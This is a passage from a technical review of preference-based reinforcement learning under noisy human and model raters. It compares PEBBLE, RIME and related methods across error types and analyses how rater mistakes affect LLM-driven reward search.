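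Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the rewards at step $t$ of each clip, and $H$ is the clip's length. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight. In the table, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the clips' total rewards, and $\delta$ is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per clip.

| Rater | Departure from the oracle | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses partly by chance, especially between similar totals | $\beta = 1$ |
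| Mistake | Reverses its answer at a fixed rate | $e = 0.1$ |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Equal | Calls the pair a tie if the totals are close | $\lvert G_1 - G_2\rvert < \delta$ |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor | $\max(G_1, G_2) < \delta$ |

For the Myopic rater, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight. The Stoc rater's error rate depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward makes its choices more reliable. The Equal and Skip raters withhold some of the oracle's answers but never give a wrong one.

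Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE and PrefPPO, two of the methods that Yu and colleagues compared with ICPL, learned fairly well from the oracle, Equal and Skip but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. They show these results in plots rather than tables, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give numbers for PEBBLE with every rater except Stoc. The first two tasks in the table, making a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk, each have a maximum return of 1,000. The last two are robot-arm tasks, with success rates in percent.

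| Rater | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| Mistake, 10 percent | 749 | – | 93 | – |
| Mistake, 30 percent | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

On Walker, short-sightedness reduced PEBBLE's return by 13 percent, and a 10 percent mistake rate reduced it by 15 percent. At a 30 percent mistake rate, the return fell by about half, even though Cheng and colleagues gave PEBBLE twice as many labels as at 10 percent.

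Ties and skipped questions did no harm, and on Quadruped they seemed to help. Returns there varied by almost 200 points between runs, so Cheng and colleagues' five runs are too few to be sure, but Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in ten. The crowd experiments described earlier also suggested that allowing ties makes labels more useful.

### Filtering out suspicious labels

Cheng and colleagues propose RIME, a version of PEBBLE that tries to detect wrong labels. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely to be wrong.

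RIME measures the contradiction as $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's answer. It trains only on labels whose value is below a threshold:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s.$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted in its last update, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the reward model gave each trusted label a probability of at least about 90 percent. The reverse of such a label would have had a probability below 10 percent, which corresponds to a value of about 2.35, the sum of the first two terms. The last term, which allows leeway while the agent's behaviour is changing quickly, is the standard deviation $s$ of the values multiplied by a factor $\beta_t$ that falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the reward model gives a label a probability below 0.1 percent, RIME reverses the label before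 training on it.

This works well against random errors. At a mistake rate of 30 percent, RIME scored 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped, 80 percent on the button task and 58.5 percent on hammering, far above PEBBLE's figures. Part of the gain came from training the reward model during an initial exploration phase, before any labels arrived. A simpler remedy, which treats every label as 95 percent certain, barely helped in either group's experiments.

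RIME still needs more labels as the error rate rises. With 10,000 labels, its success rate on the button task was 99.9 percent when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but 38.8 percent when 30 percent were wrong. Doubling the labels to 20,000 at the 30 percent error rate raised success to 80 percent. By the information formula above, a label at that error rate carries less than a quarter as much information as one at 10 percent, so doubling the labels was unlikely to make up the whole difference.

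Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their 100 labels contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task, yet RIME learned to do several flips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the contradictions had been random, the 100 labels together would have carried only about 3 bits, enough to choose one of eight options but probably too little to specify a backflip. More likely, the students erred mainly on pairs that hardly differed, or they judged the flips by a different standard from the experts.

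### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors cluster on certain kinds of pairs. They reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of an oracle's labels. Depending on the version, the errors fell mostly on pairs of clips that looked alike, pairs whose motor forces differed a lot, or pairs whose order the reward model was unsure of. Hybrid versions combined two of these rules. One adversarial version used the true labels to place errors where RIME was least likely to detect them.

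The researchers trained RIME on three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each combination, and compared all versions at the same rate of random errors. The table shows the final returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

| Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
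| Clips with very different motor forces | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure of | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips the model is unsure of | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME did worse with clustered errors than with random ones in about two thirds of the comparisons on locomotion tasks and four fifths on robot-arm tasks. These comparisons aren't independent, because all the clustered-error versions at a given error rate share one random-error baseline. If that baseline scores high by chance, every version looks harmful. On Quadruped at a 10 percent error rate, the baseline averaged 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and all eight versions fell below that average.

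One of the hybrids combines motor forces with the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues tried several weightings for it at each error rate and report what they call the optimum. If "optimum" means the most harmful weighting, this selection partly explains why the hybrid was more harmful than random errors in all 12 locomotion comparisons.

The results also depend on the task. On Walker, at error rates up to 30 percent, errors on pairs the reward model was unsure of did no more harm than random errors. Errors on similar clips often did less harm there than random errors. At a 40 percent error rate, RIME scored 360 with errors on similar clips and 120 with random errors. Similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly distorts the reward model less.

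The way RIME's filter works suggests why errors on uncertain pairs can be so damaging. If the reward model gives each clip a 50 percent chance, the right and wrong labels both have a value of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This is far below a threshold of 2.35, so the filter accepts either label. As wrong labels accumulate, the model may become confident in the wrong order, and the filter then starts to reject or reverse correct labels.

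### Did methods without a filter do better?

Li and colleagues report that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE (a version of PEBBLE that encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree). By their count, RIME did not come first in 94 percent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 percent on Walker and 56 percent on Quadruped.

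These percentages make RIME look worse than it was. If four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75 percent of the time. RIME also does better by the final returns that Li and colleagues publish than by their count. By those returns, it came first in 6 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah, 16 of 32 on Walker, 23 of 32 on Quadruped and 45 of 60 on the robot-arm tasks. A fairer conclusion is that filtering usually helped but sometimes failed badly. On HalfCheetah, with 40 percent errors on similar clips for which the model's predictions were uncertain, RIME's return was almost zero, while PEBBLE's was 280.

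SURF often did worst on HalfCheetah, perhaps because the extra labels it takes from its own reward model multiply any errors the model has already learned.

A filter can do better if its designer knows where the errors are. Li and colleagues changed RIME to give less weight to labels on similar clips, and this improved its results on Walker when they also gave it the error rate. Nobody knows that rate in advance for human raters, but a designer can get part of the benefit by letting them decline to choose between clips that look the same.

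### The errors of language models

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as raters, to see whether their errors cluster in the same way. Three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL compared images from two tasks. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 45.8 percent of its labels wrong, not much better than guessing. An agent trained on those labels still learned the task reasonably well, with a return of −201, while one trained on labels with random errors at the same rate got −2,237.

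Labels with that many random errors would carry only about 0.005 bits each, so the model's mistakes can't have been random. Li and colleagues attribute most of them to images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, and give examples. Confusing such images matters little if the model can tell an upright pole from a fallen one.

The evidence is weaker from the other task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. The three models got 30 to 46 percent of their labels wrong, and no agent learned to score reliably. In one case, the model misclassified a ball that was already in the goal as out of view. The larger models had only one training run each. On CartPole, where they made few errors, random errors at the same rate gave slightly better results than the models' own errors.

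An overall agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a judge's value. In the Gran Turismo experiments, it matters whether the model judge differed from people on close races or on obvious ones.

### A noisy pick among six rewards

Each round of a search like ICPL depends on very few judgements. Yu and colleagues say their method works even with significantly noisier labels, but their evidence comes from trials with volunteers in which nobody controlled the error rate. The figures that follow are therefore calculated rather than experimental.

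Take the six humanoids from the first round of the volunteer's run described earlier, with scores of 5.937, 4.520, 2.744, 2.517, 0.593 and 0.192. Suppose a rater picks humanoid $i$, with score $s_i$, as the best with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{b s_i}}{\sum_j e^{b s_j}},$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to six. The larger $b$ is, the more reliable the rater.

For comparison, the table includes a rater who makes random mistakes. This rater watches the videos in random order, keeps the one that seems better at each step, and gets each of the five comparisons wrong 10 percent of the time.

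| Rater | Picks the best | Picks one of the two worst | Average score of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 5.94 |
| $b = 1$ | 76% | 0.6% | 5.46 |
| 10 percent random mistakes | 71% | 4.4% | 5.17 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 50% | 6.3% | 4.61 |
| Guessing | 17% | 33% | 2.75 |

The rater with $b = 1$ fails to pick the best humanoid about a quarter of the time but loses only 0.48 points on average, because it usually picks the second-best instead. The rater with random mistakes picks the best one almost as often but is seven times as likely to pick one of the two that mostly spin around.

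The difference follows from the formulas for expected loss. When a rater of the first kind chooses between two policies whose scores differ by $d$, the expected loss is $d/(1+\exp(bd))$. As $d$ grows, each mistake loses more but mistakes become rarer, so the expected loss never exceeds about $0.28/b$. With a fixed error rate $e$, the expected loss is $e \times d$, which keeps growing with $d$.

A rater is likely to make at least one mistake over a whole search. If every round had a spread of scores like this one, a rater with $b = 1$ would pick the best candidate in all five rounds 25 percent of the time, and one with $b = 0.5$ would do so 3 percent of the time. Scores in later batches will often be closer together, which makes mistakes more frequent but reduces the loss from each one.

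### What happens after a bad pick

The LLM's knowledge limits the harm from wrong picks. It still has the task description, so it will probably keep rewarding speed even if the rater picks a slow humanoid. Open-loop sampling, which uses no picks until the end, came fairly close to ICPL on several tasks. A search with useless picks might do about as well as open-loop sampling, but it could do worse because each new batch would build on a poor reward instead of starting afresh.

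The training record in the prompt could also help, since the LLM might notice if the bad example's humanoid ran faster. However, the prompt describes the rater's labels as "the most important information" and includes an instruction not to build on the bad example. It is an open question whether an LLM would override a label that contradicts the training record, but this would be easy to test.

Later rounds give the rater more chances. The final choice is among all the round winners, so a poor pick in the third round doesn't eliminate a good winner from the first.

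Other features of the search make a bad pick more harmful than a wrong label is for an ordinary reward model. One wrong label in 1,000 is only a thousandth of the reward model's evidence. In ICPL, a single pick decides which reward the whole next batch builds on, and no other labels offset it. A record of the pick also stays in the prompt, so if it was a step backwards, the prompt will keep presenting that step to the LLM as progress.

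Choosing the wrong candidate as the worst probably matters much less, since ICPL's results show little evidence that the bad example usually helps. Also, a rater with $b = 1$ would label one of the top two humanoids as the worst less than 1 percent of the time.

Systematic preferences are more worrying than random errors because they can add up over rounds. Suppose the candidates in each batch are normally distributed around the reward they revise. An error-free rater then raises the score by about 1.3 standard deviations per round, and a rater whose judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with the score raises it by about half as much. Random errors slow the search without changing its direction. But if the rater's judgements also have a correlation of 0.5 with an irrelevant feature, such as how still the arms are, the search moves towards that feature just as quickly. After four revisions,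 the arms would be about 2.5 standard deviations stiller than at the start.

Real searches won't follow this model exactly, since the LLM may run out of useful changes or undo some of them. Yu and colleagues' synthetic experiments could test the model without recruiting anyone. The program that picks the rewards would need three new settings: random errors, errors between similar scores, and a consistent bias toward something the task description leaves out. Open-loop sampling with the same flawed rater would be the right baseline, because the rater chooses only once, at the end, so its errors can't affect later prompts.
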